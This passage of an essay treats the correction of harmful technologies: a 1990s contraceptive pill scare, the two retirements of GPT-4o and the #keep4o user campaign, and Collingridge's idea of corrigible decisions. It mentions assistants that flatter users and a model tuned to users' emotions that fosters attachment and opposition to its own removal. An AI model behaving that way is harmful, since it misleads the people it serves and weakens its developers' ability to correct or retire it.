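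Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, compared conceptions shortly before and after the announcement, adjusting for the season and the mother's age. They estimated that conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6% to 7%. Most of the effect was among women under 25 and poorer women. The Independent reported that the official abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in October 1995 to 16 in June 1996. In a population of 10 million women of that age, an increase of 1.5 per 1,000 means 15,000 more abortions a year, though the scare may not explain the whole increase.

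The warning was probably correct about the pills. Del Bono and colleagues describe the clot findings as later disproved, but *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, cites research since 1995 that again found a higher risk with third-generation pills. The risk was small either way. Estimates at the time were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on older pills, 30 on the newer ones and 60 in pregnancy. If all 1.5 million women had switched to older pills, they would have had about 225 fewer clots a year. Women who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant faced a higher risk than the one they were trying to avoid.

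Much of the harm therefore came from how the warning reached people. Mansour and Szarewski (1999) note in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* that the regulator acted before the studies were published, and that many doctors got their letter only after the news reports. A woman who rang her doctor that day might have reached someone who knew no more than she did. "Twice the risk" also sounds much worse than 15 extra cases in 100,000.

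Fear of such a panic can also suppress a warning. In the 1960s Isabel Gal suspected that hormone pregnancy tests were causing birth defects. Inman, who later listed the reasons doctors don't report reactions, privately agreed that the tests weren't essential. But he worried that publicity would lead women to stop taking contraceptive pills, which resembled the tests. He was advised not to discuss the matter, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*.

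A public warning that an assistant damages families could go wrong in a similar way. Some users would stop asking it for advice, including a few who were planning to leave a violent partner and had nobody else to ask. Others might move to an assistant that flatters them more. A better warning would give the extra risk as one more falling-out per 100 users over two years, identify the setting users should change, and reach therapists and helplines first.

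### The two removals of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version in about a day. Removing the model altogether has taken far longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users |
| Within days | OpenAI brings GPT-4o back for paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces a second removal |
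| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, except for some custom assistants |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o leaves those custom assistants, used by businesses and universities |
| 23 October 2026 | Date set for ending the oldest version that software developers could still use |
| 14 January 2027 | Date set for ending developers' access to GPT-4o |

The ChatGPT dates come from Wu, OpenAI's announcement (2026) and its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) puts the first reversal within 24 hours, while Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) says five days. One figure may be the time until the promise to restore the model, and the other the time until its actual return. The October date comes from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*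 (2026). The January date is less certain because it comes from a marketing blog, Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). If it is correct, the last public access will end 17 months after the first attempt to retire the model.

Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, read 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. Posts that described the change as forced on users were also more likely to mention rights and consent. The way the model was removed therefore seems to have added to the anger, though Lai's data can't confirm this.

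Wu's collection is larger, with 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. These figures describe campaigners, who wrote about ten posts each on average, and not GPT-4o's users in general. (Wu also sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model they were defending.)

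OpenAI justified the second removal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, and most people use ChatGPT for free. Clubic points out that 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people.

Strong resistance to a model's removal does not show whether the model was good or bad for people. Patients also protest when a regulator removes a drug that helps them. According to Techzine, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said some users had told the company that nobody had ever supported them before. Taking a drug doesn't usually lead patients to defend it, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. In that case, using the model would itself make reversal harder, and the most affected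 users would object most strongly.

OpenAI said it was removing GPT-4o because most people had moved to newer models and these had improved. It did not give harm as a reason. The manufacturer of the antidepressant nefazodone likewise cited commercial reasons, while European regulators withdrew the drug because of liver damage. Such explanations may both be true, but a removal described only as a product decision gives the designers of the next model no finding about harm to use.

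The newer models also kept some of what users had liked. OpenAI says these users' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendly style and adjust the assistant's warmth. This may be a good compromise, since warmth is not sycophancy. But a monitor who recorded only the model's name would conclude that the exposure had ended, even though some users had recreated it in the settings.

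Doctors reduce some drugs gradually because stopping them suddenly makes patients ill. OpenAI gave no notice before retiring models in August 2025 and about two weeks' notice in January 2026. In May 2026, according to its release notes, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3. Longer notice gives people time to rebuild their routines, but if a model is doing harm, 90 days' notice also means three more months of exposure.

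### What remains after the model has changed

Suppose the developer replaces the affirming default overnight, and the man's assistant now asks how his sister sees the quarrel. He has spent three years taking every disagreement to an assistant first, and his habits will take longer to change. He may find the new assistant cold and look for another. Even if he keeps it, he can't repair the relationship unless he starts to doubt a judgment about his sister that he has repeated many times, and unless she answers when he calls.

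Institutions change even more slowly. Suppose the thirty schools that adopted a harsh lateness rule on an assistant's advice each review their rules every five years. If the reviews are evenly spread and every school drops the rule at its next one, half the schools will still have it two and a half years after the developer corrects the advice. In practice, some will keep it after that review because nobody remembers where it came from or because a neighbouring school has copied it.

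Expectations may be the hardest to undo, because they depend on other people. If most people in a town have stopped expecting apologies after a quarrel, a person who apologises may look weak or guilty, so even someone who regrets the change has a reason not to apologise. Many people would have to change together, and each would need to believe that the others were changing too. Changing an AI system's default so that it suggests apologies to all its users in the same month could help, but that would spread another norm through AI, with unknown effects of its own.

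All this takes years, so an investigator who sees no improvement three months after the update cannot conclude that the old default was harmless.

### Decisions that are cheap to correct

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He attributed the difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies and habits come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them as well. The #keep4o users who had built their work around one model are a small example.

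Collingridge thought that people usually make these decisions in ignorance, without even reliable probabilities, so better forecasting would not solve the problem. He recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, or corrigible, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little harm before they remove it. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often reduce his advice to watching for errors. Collingridge also wanted people to keep several options open, to prefer technologies that still work tolerably after a mistake, and to limit entrenchment as it develops.

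By his definition, the affirming default is not corrigible, because discovering the mistake takes at least two years, even though a developer could then replace the default in a day. The developer can still keep the first release small, which in the earlier calculation limited the harm to 10,000 cases instead of a million.

Keeping several options open would also help. If assistants have different defaults for family quarrels, a mistake in one affects fewer people, and users of the others can serve as a comparison group. Competition doesn't guarantee this variety, since flattery is common across models. For institutions, an expiry date is probably the simplest safeguard. A school that adopts a rule on an assistant's advice could record the advice and let the rule lapse after two years unless the staff vote to renew it.

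Corrigibility has drawbacks. Old versions take up computing power, and people can't plan around a product that might change at any time. A small first release also delays the benefits of a good norm. If the affirming default would have helped 2% of people leave a cruel relative or recover from unfair guilt, withholding it from 99 million people for two years would leave nearly 2 million without that help during that time. The case for waiting depends on judging the harm to be worse, or harder to repair, than the lost benefit.

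Some #keep4o campaigners have asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which would be much harder to correct. QbitAI reports that one of them proposed this in October 2026. Anyone with suitable computers could then run the model indefinitely, and neither OpenAI nor a regulator could withdraw it. OpenAI could instead keep a private copy for approved researchers, who could rerun old conversations when a harm appeared years later. That would preserve the evidence without returning the model to public use, but it would not give the campaigners what they want.

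Easy reversal can also undo good decisions. In August 2025, OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days after users protested because it still had the model. This corrected a mistake if GPT-4o was helping most of the people who asked for it, but undid a correction if it was slowly harming them. Nobody had the long-term evidence to tell which had happened.
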